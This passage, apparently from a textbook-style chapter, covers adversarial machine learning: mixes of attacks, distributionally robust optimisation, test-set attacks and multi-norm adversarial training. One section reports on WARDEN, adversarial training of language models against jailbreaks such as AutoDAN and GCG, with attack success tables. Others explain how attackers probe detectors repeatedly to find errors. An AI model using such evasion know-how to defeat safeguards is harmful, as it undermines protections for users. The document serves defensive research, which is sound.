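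Li and colleagues found an even sharper separation in malware detection in 2026. Their detector turns each program into an image and classifies the image. One attacker used PGD to change the image directly, so the changed image might not correspond to any working program. The other used MalGuise, which alters the program itself but preserves what it does. Without a defence, PGD succeeded every time and MalGuise 13% of the time. Training on MalGuise's output cut MalGuise's success rate to between 3% and 5% but left PGD's at 100%. Training against PGD did not reliably help against MalGuise. At two of the three alarm thresholds, nearly all the PGD-trained detectors did as badly as the undefended one or worse.

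A small variation on a known attack may be enough to fool models that resist the original. In *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) slightly transformed the perturbation from FGSM, the old one-step attack, before adding it to the image. Models that had done well against both ordinary FGSM and the much stronger AutoAttack were vulnerable to the transformed version.

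*A Guide to Robust Generalization* trained 80 combinations of network and training loss on each of six datasets, always against L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, and compared their rankings under the five perturbation types. The average correlation between rankings was about 0.8, so a network that did well under one type tended to do well under the others. The correlation was weaker among small networks, at about 0.6. (The average ignores the sign of each correlation, so any negative ones would have raised it.) But rankings can agree even when every network's accuracy drops sharply. If three networks score 80%, 70% and 60% under one attack and 20%, 10% and 5% under another, the rankings agree perfectly. The result is useful to someone choosing a network but gives little reassurance to someone who has to keep using it under a new attack.

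### One budget at a time

A model that is robust to perturbations of one size can also fail against those of another, as the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues did above a budget of 0.3. Li and colleagues trained malware detectors at one budget and attacked them at another. Against their best method, trained at 2/255, PGD succeeded 2–5% of the time at that budget. At 8/255, it succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 9% against a detector trained at 8/255 (both figures are for a threshold at which 2% of harmless programs raise an alarm). Training at 8/255 also reduced detection of unaltered malware by 10–16% relative to the undefended detector, compared with at most 8% for training at 2/255.

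A developer may not know which budget to prepare for. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) points out that the threat level is often unknown or changing when a model is in use. In its tests, an ordinary adversarially trained network separated the classes into clear clusters in its internal representation when the attack matched the one used in training, but the clusters broke up as the mismatch grew.

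Which model is most robust may depend on the perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured robust accuracy over ranges of budgets and found that the curves for different models can cross. When they moved the L2 budget away from the benchmark's standard value, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places in the ranking. They recommend comparing entire curves, which avoids relying on one arbitrary budget but leaves open which attacks to run and how freely the attacker may choose among them.

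### What the attacker may choose

Suppose a model normally classifies ten inputs correctly. Attack A makes it fail on inputs 1 to 4, and attack B makes it fail on inputs 3 to 5. The error rate depends on how the attacker combines the two attacks.

| Attacker's choice | Inputs the model gets wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix of A and B | 3 and 4 always; 1, 2 and 5 half the time | 0.35 |
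| Best mix (A alone) | 1 to 4 | 0.4 |
| Best attack for each input | 1 to 5 | 0.5 |

The error rates always come in this order, though some may be equal. Write Rᵢ for the model's risk when the attacker always uses Aᵢ. Then for any mix,

w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ ≤ maxᵢ Rᵢ ≤ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ maxᵢ L(θ, Aᵢ(x), y) ]

An attack mix drifts towards a single attack because of the left-hand inequality. The mix's risk is a weighted average of the individual attacks' risks, so it can't exceed the highest of them. An attacker can always reach that maximum by putting all the weight on the highest-risk attack.

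The right-hand inequality holds because that same attack's loss on each input is at most the largest loss that any of the attacks causes there, and averaging over the inputs preserves the inequality. The two sides are equal only if one attack causes the largest loss on essentially every input, as A would in the example if B failed on number 5.

The left-hand result holds because risk is linear in the weights. In the example, moving one percentage point of the attacker's inputs from B to A raises the error rate by 0.01 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.001, whatever the current mix. The attacker therefore gains from each such move until no inputs are left in B. *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to replace a maximum over all mixes with a maximum over the separate attacks.

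The error rate is linear in the mix only if the model is fixed. If the developer retrains in response to the mix, each Rᵢ changes with the mix, and concentrating on one attack may stop working, as it did for the spammers Dalvi and colleagues described when the filter relearned after each round. An attacker may also be unable to rely on a single attack. If a monitoring system would notice any attack that made up more than 70% of the traffic, the attacker's best mix in the example would be 70% A and 30% B, with an error rate of 0.37.

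Choosing the best attack for each input takes more knowledge than choosing the best mix, which only requires knowing which attack works most often. The attacker has to know which attack works on each input, or be able to try several. A white-box attacker can test them all on a private copy of the model and send only one that works. A black-box attacker can get the same result by sending every version, if failures have no consequences and one success is enough. If the first failed attempt gets the attacker blocked, the per-input figure is too pessimistic.

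Ibrahim and colleagues' MNIST results show how large these differences can be. They trained one of their models with a penalty on differences in loss between attacks. The figures here exclude one attack that they had made too strong for any of their models. Against the other eight, the model's accuracy was 42.1% under the worst single attack (the stronger Carlini–Wagner) and 25.9% when the attacker could choose the attack for each image. Under an even mix of the eight, it would have been about 63%. A developer who reported that average would therefore give an accuracy more than twice what the model achieved when the attacker could choose for each image.

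The omitted attack was PGD with a budget of 0.4 instead of the usual 0.3. It alone cut this model's accuracy to 4.0%, so including it would have lowered both the worst-attack and per-image figures to 4.0% or less. How freely the attacker can choose among attacks and which attacks are available are separate assumptions, and either can determine the result.

When one attack dominates, letting the attacker choose a different attack for each image adds little. On CIFAR-10, again without one attack that was too strong for every model, a network trained only on L∞ PGD was 17.4% accurate under the strongest single attack and 16.9% accurate under the strongest attack for each image. Scionis and colleagues still recommend combining attacks image by image, because a set of attacks can find small perturbations that no single attack finds on every image. AutoAttack combines its four attacks in a similar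 way.

### Distributionally robust optimisation and the ambiguity set

All of these attackers fit into one problem. Let 𝒰 be the set of distributions that the attacker can produce. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the model that does best under the worst of them:

min over θ of [ max over Q in 𝒰 of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼Q [ L(θ, x, y) ] ]

The set 𝒰 is called the ambiguity set. The developer moves first, as in a Stackelberg game. If the inner maximum for a given model is 0.3, the model's risk is at most 0.3 under every distribution in the set, but this bound does not apply to distributions outside it.

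Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is older than adversarial machine learning. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The paper describes DRO as a blend of stochastic programming, which minimises the average loss under one known distribution, and robust optimisation, which prepares for the worst single outcome in a set without using probabilities.

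We express our assumptions about the attacker in our choice of ambiguity set. The table gives four examples, from an attacker who can do nothing to one who can make any change within a budget.

| Ambiguity set | What the attacker can do | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|
| D alone | Nothing | The ordinary risk |
| All mixes of A₁ to Aₖ | Choose the shares | The risk under the worst single attack |
| All mixes whose shares may depend on the input | Choose an attack for each input | The average of the largest losses over the k attacks |
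| All distributions reachable by moving each input by at most ε | Make any change within the budget | The average of the largest losses within the budget |

The last row is the adversarial training problem of Mądry and colleagues, in which each input has its own budget. One perturbation budget therefore already defines an ambiguity set, based on a particular assumption about the attacker. Other sets allow the attacker to send some inputs more often than others, or limit the distance between whole distributions.

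Enlarging the set of distributions can never lower the largest risk, because every distribution in the original set is still available. The third set in the table contains the second, because a mix with the same shares for every input is a special case of one whose shares may vary. The largest risk over the third set is therefore at least as high as the largest risk over the second.

These sets don't all fit the standard DRO problem, in which Kuhn and colleagues define the ambiguity set independently of the decision, here the choice of θ. The set in the last row meets this condition because it includes every change within the budget, whatever the model. The two sets built from named attacks do not, because attacks like PGD produce different images for different models. During training against such attacks, the set changes with every update, so the theorems of DRO may not carry over unchanged.

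The developer must also decide whether 𝒰 should describe all the model's inputs or only the attacker's. In a model from robust statistics that Peter Huber introduced in 1964, most of the data come from the true distribution D, and a fraction κ comes from an arbitrary distribution Q. A deployed model's inputs would then follow (1 − κ)D + κQ. Suppose attackers send 1% of the inputs and succeed 90% of the time, while the error rate on ordinary inputs is 5%. The overall error rate is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 5.9%. That may be the right number for someone running a photo-sorting service. But it obscures the attackers' 90% success rate, and a single successful attack on a network can do serious damage, so for someone guarding a network it makes more sense to measure the risk on the attacker's inputs alone.

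A set can also be too large to be useful. If 𝒰 contained every distribution of images and labels, the attacker could pair any image with whichever label the model gave the lowest probability. The best response on CIFAR-10 would be to give each of the ten classes a probability of 10% for every image. This would hold the cross-entropy loss to about 2.3, but the model would be useless for classifying images.

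Kuhn and colleagues describe a common compromise of including only distributions within some radius of a reference distribution, usually the one formed by the available data. In many applications the radius allows for sampling error, so it can shrink towards zero as data accumulate, and DRO then approaches ordinary risk minimisation. There is no such reason to shrink a radius that allows for an attacker. A million more photographs would tell the developer more about D, but the attacker could still make all the same changes.

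## Attackers who concentrate on inputs the model gets wrong

An attacker doesn't have to alter inputs, because most models get some ordinary ones wrong and the attacker can choose to send only those. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) called the simplest version the test set attack, in which the attacker sends unaltered inputs and hopes that the model gets one wrong. In 2019, Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper, studied what happens if the attacker then keeps resending that input for as long as the model stays in use.

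### Finding one mistake and repeating it

Let r be the model's error rate on ordinary inputs and m the number of inputs the attacker can send. An attacker who draws inputs at random needs 1/r tries on average to find a mistake. In Goodfellow's example, r is 2% and m is 10,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set. The attacker finds a mistake on the 50th try on average, then repeats that input for the remaining 9,950. That produces 9,951 errors, or 99.51%, from a model that would get 2% wrong if the attacker sent each test image once. Luck changes this result little, since there is a 36% chance that the attacker needs more than 50 tries but only a 5% chance of needing more than 150.

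Adversarial training doesn't stop an attacker from searching for unaltered images that the model gets wrong, because it lowers the error rate on altered images. It often shortens the search, because it tends to raise the error rate on unaltered ones. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, it cut the average search from about 21 tries to 8. If the attacker also altered each image, even a model with 90% robust accuracy would fail after about ten tries.

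Goodfellow estimates that the model in the example would need an r of roughly 1 in 10,000 to keep the total error at 5%. The estimate uses the formula (m − 1/r)/m, which assumes every attacker needs the average number of tries, 1/r, to find a mistake. Some attackers find one much sooner, and averaging the error over all attackers gives about 38% at that r. Keeping this average at 5% would take an r of about 1 in 100,000. Goodfellow suspects that even 1 in 10,000 is unachievable for many tasks, because some inputs are ambiguous for any classifier. For any r above zero, the total error approaches 100% as m grows.

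The attack is weaker when the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. Goodfellow roughly estimates the effect by dividing r by the number of classes, which raises the average search on CIFAR-10 from 50 tries to 500. In speech recognition, the output is a whole sentence, and there are so many possible sentences that searching for an input that produces a specific wrong one is hopeless.

### When the attacker can afford to keep trying

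Goodfellow contrasts two cases. In the first, a guard photographs everyone who arrives at a secure building, and a face-recognition system checks the photographs against a list of people with access. An intruder wears glasses with a pattern designed to fool the system. Each failed attempt may end in arrest, so the intruder can't keep trying at the door until the system makes a mistake, and a low error rate deters intruders.

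The deterrent weakens if the system is commercially available, because attackers can buy a copy and test faces and glasses in private until they find a combination that works reliably. The error rate on altered faces is still somewhat useful here because it is roughly the share of people who could get in with the right glasses. If that share is very low, the attackers may struggle to find someone with both a suitable face and the necessary skills.

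The other case is a detector of fake images that misses, say, one fake in a hundred. A propagandist can upload candidates from anonymous accounts, see which ones the detector flags, and lose nothing when it catches one. After about 100 uploads, an image gets through. The propagandist can then spread it widely, and having passed the detector makes it more believable than if no detector existed. Many different pictures would damage the same politician, so it doesn't much matter which one gets through.

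Many systems fall between these two. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban a user the first time they try to upload a prohibited image. If a system allows three tries, an attacker succeeds about 6% of the time against a model with a 2% error rate, and about 0.6% of the time against one with a 0.2% error rate.

### The case for lowering ordinary error

Gilmer and colleagues argued from the test set attack that developers should assume any rise in ordinary test error makes a system less secure. Many published defences against small perturbations raised this error, which made the simplest attack easier. They also doubted that real attackers limit themselves to small perturbations. By drawing a line at a random angle across handwritten digits, they fooled the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues in a median of six tries, without needing access to the model's parameters.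 They recommended reducing errors on ordinary images and on randomly transformed images, including kinds of transformation held back from training.

Goodfellow disagreed in a separate subsection of the same paper, arguing that the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared with other models. The one-step attack FGSM reaches only an extremely small part of the space of possible images, yet it finds an error almost every time against most undefended models. Goodfellow would choose between models by estimating how often attackers will be present. For one pair of models in the paper, the more robust one was the better choice only if attackers using a particular ten-step attack sent at least 7.1% of the inputs.

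The 2019 paper adds that a lower error rate makes an attacker search longer for an error, but once the attacker finds one, they can still use it repeatedly. Gilmer and colleagues' evidence partly supports this. They cite an artificial dataset on which an attacker allowed to perturb inputs could reliably find errors in a model with a test error below 1 in 100 million. But networks trained on that dataset were already almost as robust as their test error allowed, so the only way to make them much more robust was to reduce that error.

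### A limit on how far the attacker can concentrate

A simple model of the attacker shows where each side is right. Suppose the attacker changes only how often each input appears. Let v(x, y) = Q(x, y)/D(x, y) be the factor by which the attacker's distribution Q raises or lowers the probability of an input, and suppose this factor is at most c.

Under D, the model's mistakes have a total probability of r. Under Q they can have at most cr, and of course no more than 1. The attacker can always reach the smaller of these two limits:

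- If cr is at most 1, the attacker multiplies the probability of every mistake by c and scales down the correctly classified inputs to make room.
- If cr is more than 1, the attacker drops the correctly classified inputs altogether and multiplies the probability of every mistake by 1/r, which is less than c.

So

worst-case error = min(1, c·r)

With an ordinary error rate of 2%, the worst case is 20% for c = 10 and 100% for c = 50 or more.

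As long as c is below 1/r, halving the ordinary error halves the worst-case error, and the advice of Gilmer and colleagues is exactly right. Above that point, the worst-case error is 100%, and small reductions in r don't lower it. Goodfellow's attacker is far above 1/r, because sending one of 10,000 test images every time multiplies its probability by 10,000. Only a model with no mistakes on the test set would avoid a worst-case error of 100% against this attacker.

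A moderate c suits attackers who can only roughly target the inputs the model gets wrong. An attacker who sends only airplanes, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, has a c of 10. In general, sending only inputs from a group that makes up a share α of the data gives c = 1/α. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) uses this kind of worst case for a different purpose, to protect every subpopulation of a given size without knowing in advance which one the model performs badly on.

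The same derivation works for an attacker who chooses the starting images and then perturbs them, with the error rate under perturbation replacing r. For a model with 75% robust accuracy, c = 4 is enough to bring the worst-case error rate to 100%.

### Conditional value at risk and f-divergences

Cross-entropy and similar losses distinguish bad mistakes from mild ones. An attacker with a limit of c then fills up the inputs with the highest losses first, and the worst-case risk is the average loss over the worst 1/c of the inputs. This quantity is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α = 1/c, which financial firms use to describe how much they would lose on average in their worst cases. (Some works count the level from the other end. In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), the limit is 1/(1 − α).)

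CVaR seems to require a separate weight for every training example, but there is an equivalent form with only one extra number:

CVaR = min over η of [ η + (1/α) · E max(L − η, 0) ]

η acts as a cutoff, and only losses above it contribute to the average. A developer can lower this expression by adjusting θ and η together. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) proved that for convex losses, the number of gradient computations needed grows in proportion to 1/α and doesn't depend on training set size. In the paper's experiments with linear models on digits and ImageNet photographs, training on small batches took 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than training on the full dataset.

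A hard limit on v is one way to keep Q close to D. An f-divergence limits the weights as a group:

D_f(Q‖D) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ f(v(x, y)) ] ≤ ρ

The function f is convex and equals zero at v = 1, so leaving every probability unchanged costs nothing. The radius ρ sets how far the attacker may go in total. Two choices are common:

- f(v) = v log v gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The attacker's best weights grow exponentially with the loss, in proportion to exp(L/γ), where γ depends on ρ.
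- f(v) = (v − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence. The best weights grow in a straight line with the loss, except that none can fall below zero.

The table shows the attacker's best distribution over four inputs that are equally likely under D.

| Loss | Under D | Limit c = 2 | Chi-square, ρ = 0.26 | KL, ρ = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
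| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 3.2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| **Average loss** | 1.00 | 1.85 | 1.65 | 2.00 |

During training, the developer computes these weights from the current losses, updates the model to reduce the weighted average loss, and repeats. No distribution in these sets includes a new input, because v can only multiply probabilities that D already assigns. The sets therefore don't cover an attacker who perturbs images, unless the developer first replaces each loss with the loss after perturbation.

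### Why the worst case may select the same classifier

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) objected that when success is measured by error rate, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error is the one with the lowest ordinary error.

The formula min(1, c·r) shows why for a hard limit. If one classifier gets 2% wrong and another 3%, their worst cases at c = 10 are 20% and 30%, and no choice of c puts the second ahead. Hu and colleagues proved the same for f-divergences. Every mistake counts as 1 and every correct answer as 0, so the attacker gains nothing by favouring one mistake over another. Because f is convex, evening out the weights among the mistakes, and separately among the correct answers, never increases the divergence. The attacker therefore needs only one weight for mistakes and one for correct answers,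 and the worst-case error depends on the model only through r. It rises with r until it reaches 1, and models with a higher r than that all tie at 1. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) later gave a short proof for CVaR.

Hu and colleagues extended the objection to training, where developers use a smoother loss instead of the error rate. If the model can represent any function and the developer knows D exactly, training on the worst case with cross-entropy or a similar loss still leads to the best classifier for D. For limited data and a limited model, they showed that if the model has a single numerical output, as in two-class classification, any solution of the reweighted problem also solves an ordinary training problem with a steeper loss. A steeper loss puts more emphasis on outliers, including mislabelled examples.

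The result on error rates depends on two conditions that a developer could change. One is that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. Zhai and colleagues give the example of five classifiers, each 90% accurate, with at most one of the five wrong on any input. Used alone, each classifier gets everything wrong on its worst tenth of the data. Choosing one of the five at random for each query lowers the error on the worst tenth to 20%, with the same average accuracy. But they point out that someone who can apply repeatedly for a credit card may keep applying until the random choice is favourable.

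The other condition is that the attacker can reweight each input separately. As a remedy, Hu and colleagues divide the data into groups and let the attacker change only the groups' shares. Suppose that, on two groups of equal size, classifier A gets 0% of one and 10% of the other wrong, while classifier B gets 6% of each wrong. At c = 2, an attacker who can reweight individual inputs causes error rates of 10% for A and 12% for B, so A is better, as it is on ordinary data. An attacker who can change only the groups' shares causes error rates of 10% for A and 6% for B, so B is better. For the chi-square divergence and a small radius, the worst case over groups is the ordinary error plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the error across groups, so the developer is rewarded for making the groups' error rates more equal.

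Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, using classes as the groups and a KL radius of 0.5. On all eight datasets, reweighting individual examples gave a higher average error on ordinary data than plain training did. Reweighting groups usually lowered the worst-case error over groups but raised the ordinary error. On a letter-recognition dataset, it cut the worst-case error from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%. On a set of satellite images, it raised the ordinary error from 25.2% to 32.2% and didn't improve the worst-case error.

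The developer has to supply the groups, which might be classes, subcategories, or times and places of collection. They could also be types of attack, a case that has its own methods. Groups make sense if the attacker's choices follow them. They don't protect against an attacker who looks for individual mistakes, because that attacker can pick the worst input within any group.

### Reweighting jailbreaks

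In May 2026, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, applied KL reweighting to language models under the name WARDEN. They started from existing methods that train a model on harmful requests. These methods perturb the request's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside the model, to make a harmful answer more likely, and then train the model to prefer a safe answer anyway. They normally average the losses over a batch of requests. WARDEN instead minimises

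λρ + (λ + μ) · log E[ exp( L / (λ + μ) ) ]

over the model's parameters and over λ ≥ 0. This is another way of writing the worst case over all reweightings within a KL radius of ρ, minus a small penalty, with strength μ, that keeps the calculation stable. When λ + μ is large, the weights are nearly equal. When it is small, the requests with the highest losses dominate. One version of WARDEN learns λ gradually along with the model, and another solves for the best λ at every training step.

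The three base methods were CAT, which also trains on harmless conversations so that the model stays useful; CAPO, which instead keeps the model close to its original version; and MixAT, which adds attacks that change the actual words. The four models were fairly old and had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues tested them with 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and four kinds of attack: the plain request, jailbreaks written by people, and two automated methods, AutoDAN and GCG. The table shows the average success rate across the four attacks, followed by the share of 40 harmless queries that the model answered properly.

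| Model | Base method | No reweighting | WARDEN, λ learned | WARDEN, λ solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 7.5% / 90% | 3.9% / 100% | 6.3% / 97.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAPO | 22.6% / 97.5% | 19.8% / 55% | 12.1% / 47.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | MixAT | 1.3% / 97.5% | 0% / 100% | – |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 10.0% / 100% | 5.6% / 95% | 5.8% / 95% |
| Mistral 7B | CAPO | 44.1% / 97.5% | 38.6% / 95% | 20.6% / 95% |
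| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 10.6% / 97.5% | 7.8% / 97.5% | 6.5% / 97.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | CAPO | 0% / 85% | 0.3% / 97.5% | 0.1% / 97.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 6.3% / 100% | 0% / 65% | 4.5% / 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 3.1% / 90% | 1.3% / 100% | – |

The clearest gain is for CAPO on Mistral, where attacks succeeded less than half as often and the model remained about as useful. The similar drop on Zephyr is much less impressive, because that model failed on more than half of the harmless queries. Several of the other differences amount to one or two requests out of 40. The CAT figures come from models that Zhang, Birrell and colleagues retrained. The versions that CAT's developers released did better, at 5% on Zephyr and 1.3% on Llama 3, both lower than WARDEN's results with λ solved.

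Reweighting also needs tuning. On Mistral with CAPO, the best radius was about 0.1, and larger ones made attacks more successful, probably because a few extreme examples dominated the training. With λ fixed at 5, the attack success rate was 53.6%, higher than with no reweighting. Reweighting adds little computation, since the attacks used in training stay the same and finding λ is a search over a single number. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues describe the computation as comparable to that of the base methods and report that all their experiments together took at least 1,162 GPU-hours.

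Hu and colleagues' objection applies to evaluation. An attack on a given request either succeeds or fails, so an attacker who can favour some requests by up to a factor of c succeeds at a rate of min(1, c × the average rate). Ranking models by this worst case would give the same order as ranking them by the average. The part of the objection about steeper losses also applies. For any fixed λ, minimising the logarithm of an average is the same as minimising the average itself, so WARDEN amounts to ordinary training on exp(L/(λ + μ)) instead of L.

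But the improvements in the table are compatible with the objection, because a steeper loss can either raise or lower a limited model's average error. It raised the error in Hu and colleagues' experiments and mostly lowered it here, perhaps because a high loss in jailbreak training more often signals a real weakness than a mislabelled example. WARDEN's results are therefore evidence that its training loss is better, but they don't show more resistance to attackers who seek out the worst requests than the lower average error would bring. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues also caution that emphasising hard examples of known attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to very different ones.

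### Inputs chosen after seeing the responses

An ambiguity set contains distributions, but an attacker who searches for mistakes chooses each input based on the model's earlier answers. According to Goodfellow, a new distribution Q breaks the "identically distributed" part of the i.i.d. assumption, while repeating a mistake breaks the "independent" part.

Two attackers face a model with a 2% error rate. One has a complete list of the model's mistakes and sends a random one each time. The other searches until it finds a mistake, then sends that one repeatedly. Before the search begins, nobody knows which mistake it will find, so any given input after the search has the same distribution as the first attacker's inputs, which is D restricted to the mistakes, with v = 50. The reweighting formula therefore gives an error rate of 100% for both. But the first attacker sends different images and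 the second sends the same image thousands of times, so a model that changes after deployment could treat them differently.

The worst-case bound can still hold for an attacker who adapts. If the next input always comes from some distribution in the set, whatever has happened so far, then the chance of an error at each step is at most the worst case, and so is the average chance over the whole sequence. An attacker who searches for a mistake and then repeats it breaks this condition, because once the search finds one, the next input is certain to be that one. A developer who assumes c = 10 needs to check that the limit holds for the next input given everything the attacker has seen, not just for traffic averaged over many attackers.

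Gilmer and colleagues note that if an attacker's procedure ignores the model, it defines a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. That doesn't work against attacks like PGD, which change whenever the developer retrains the model. Goodfellow notes that if the attacker searches for errors on a private copy of the model, the deployed model makes mistakes from the attacker's first input onwards, and its owner never sees the failed attempts that might have given a warning.

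## Training against the worst mix of known attacks

A developer who knows which attacks people use can train on all of them. The developer then has to decide how much each attack should count, which depends on how freely the attacker can switch between them.

### Training on the average or on the worst

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tried two strategies that both run every attack on every training image. The "avg" strategy lowers the average loss over all the altered copies of an image, while the "max" strategy trains only on the copy with the highest loss. Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis*, point out that the avg strategy prepares a model for an attacker who picks an attack at random each time, and the max strategy for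 one who picks the most harmful attack for each image.

Tramèr and Boneh tested both on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8. They measured what later papers call union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under all of the attacks. A network trained only on L∞ attacks was 71.0% accurate under those attacks, but its union accuracy was 16.4%. Union accuracy was 53.1% with training only on L1 attacks, 59.4% with the avg strategy and 61.1% with the max strategy.

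Training on both attacks was clearly better than training on one. If a single network matched the best specialist against each attack, and its failures overlapped as much as possible, its union accuracy would be 66.2%, but the max strategy fell about five points short. Both networks had fitted the training data perfectly, so the shortfall appeared only on new images.

### A task in which no model resists both attacks

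Tramèr and Boneh also proved that for one simple task, a model cannot resist both L∞ and L1 attacks. The task has two equally likely labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label with a fixed probability, say 95%. It also has d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Their mean is η for the label +1 and −η for the label −1, where η is proportional to 1/√d.

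Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but the sum of all d of them is very informative. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sum averages 300 for one label and −300 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

Suppose the label is +1. An L∞ attack with a budget of 2η, or 0.06, can lower every weak feature by 0.06. That lowers their sum from about 300 to about −300 but barely moves the strong feature. An L1 attack with a budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from 1 to −1, but can lower the sum by at most 2. A model that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the L∞ attack but fails under the L1 attack. A model that relies on the sum resists the L1 attack but fails under the L∞ attack.

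By the theorem, no classifier can avoid this by using the features better. Its error rates under the two attacks must average at least 50%, the error rate of a model that always answers "+1". A second theorem gives almost the same result for L∞ attacks combined with small rotations and shifts of an image, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

Both proofs depend on this artificial distribution, in which features are either very strong or very weak. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data. Their CIFAR-10 results suggest the conflict is milder for photographs, since the max strategy lost about five points instead of failing altogether.

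### Picking the worst norm at every step

The max strategy runs a complete attack for each norm and compares only the results. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged the attacks into one, which they called multi steepest descent (MSD). Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
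2. From that image, take one trial step for each norm, and project each result back within that norm's budget.
3. Keep the result with the highest loss and continue from there.

The attack can therefore start in the direction that suits L∞ and finish with a perturbation that fits the L1 budget. Separate attacks can't do this, because each searches only its own set of allowed changes.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1.

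| Training | Unaltered images | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The max strategy had a lower union accuracy than avg, even though it is designed to maximize union accuracy. On MNIST, max did better than avg, with 42.1% against 34.9%, and MSD reached 58.4%. Maini and colleagues blame unreliable training. Only 10% of the settings they tried for max on MNIST gave a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of the settings for MSD gave more than 50%.

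Part of the trouble on MNIST was gradient masking, in which a model's loss is so flat around an image that its gradient can't guide an attack. Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained on L∞ attacks learn filters that ignore brightness below a threshold. Most pixels in MNIST are black, and an L∞ attack can't brighten them enough to pass the threshold. L1 and L2 attacks can, because they may change a few pixels a lot, but the gradient is zero until a pixel passes the threshold. PGD therefore fails, and the model seems robust to all three norms. Against attacks that don't use gradients, Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST network was only about 50% accurate.

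Gradient masking is a problem for any method that weights attacks by their losses. If the model has masked the gradient that an attack relies on, the attack's loss will be low and the method will give it too little weight.

### Shared weights and weights for each input

The avg strategy fixes the attack mix at equal shares. A developer who expects the attacker to choose the mix can instead solve

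min over θ of [ max over w of ( w₁R₁(θ) + … + wₖRₖ(θ) ) ]

where Rᵢ(θ) is the model's risk under attack i and w is the attack mix. All inputs share the same weights. This is group DRO, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) applied to neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their groups were kinds of data, such as photographs of waterbirds taken on land. Here each group contains the inputs altered by one attack.

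Wang, Zhang and colleagues, whose min-max framework from 2019 also covers other problems, put the maximum inside the average:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over w of ( w₁L(θ, A₁(x), y) + … + wₖL(θ, Aₖ(x), y) ) ]

Every input now has its own weights. Without further changes, this is the problem that the max strategy tries to solve.

Using the same attack weights for every input represents an attacker who can choose only the mix, while giving each input its own weights represents one who can choose the best attack for each input.

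The two formulations can favour different models. Suppose there are ten inputs. Model 1 fails on inputs 1 to 3 under attack A and on inputs 4 to 6 under attack B, while model 2 fails on inputs 1 to 4 under both. With attack weights shared across inputs, the worst-case error rates are 0.3 for model 1 and 0.4 for model 2, so model 1 is better. If the attacker can choose an attack for each input, the rates are 0.6 and 0.4, so model 2 is better.

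This matters more for some networks than for others. The MSD network on CIFAR-10 was 48.0% accurate under the worst single norm and 47.0% accurate when the attacker could choose the norm for each image, so the same images tended to fail under several norms. The gap was larger for the max strategy on MNIST, where accuracy fell from 51.0% to 42.1%.

### Updating the weights

Training with weights alternates between the attacker's side of the problem and the developer's. With shared weights, one round goes like this:

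1. Run every attack on a batch of training inputs, against the current model.
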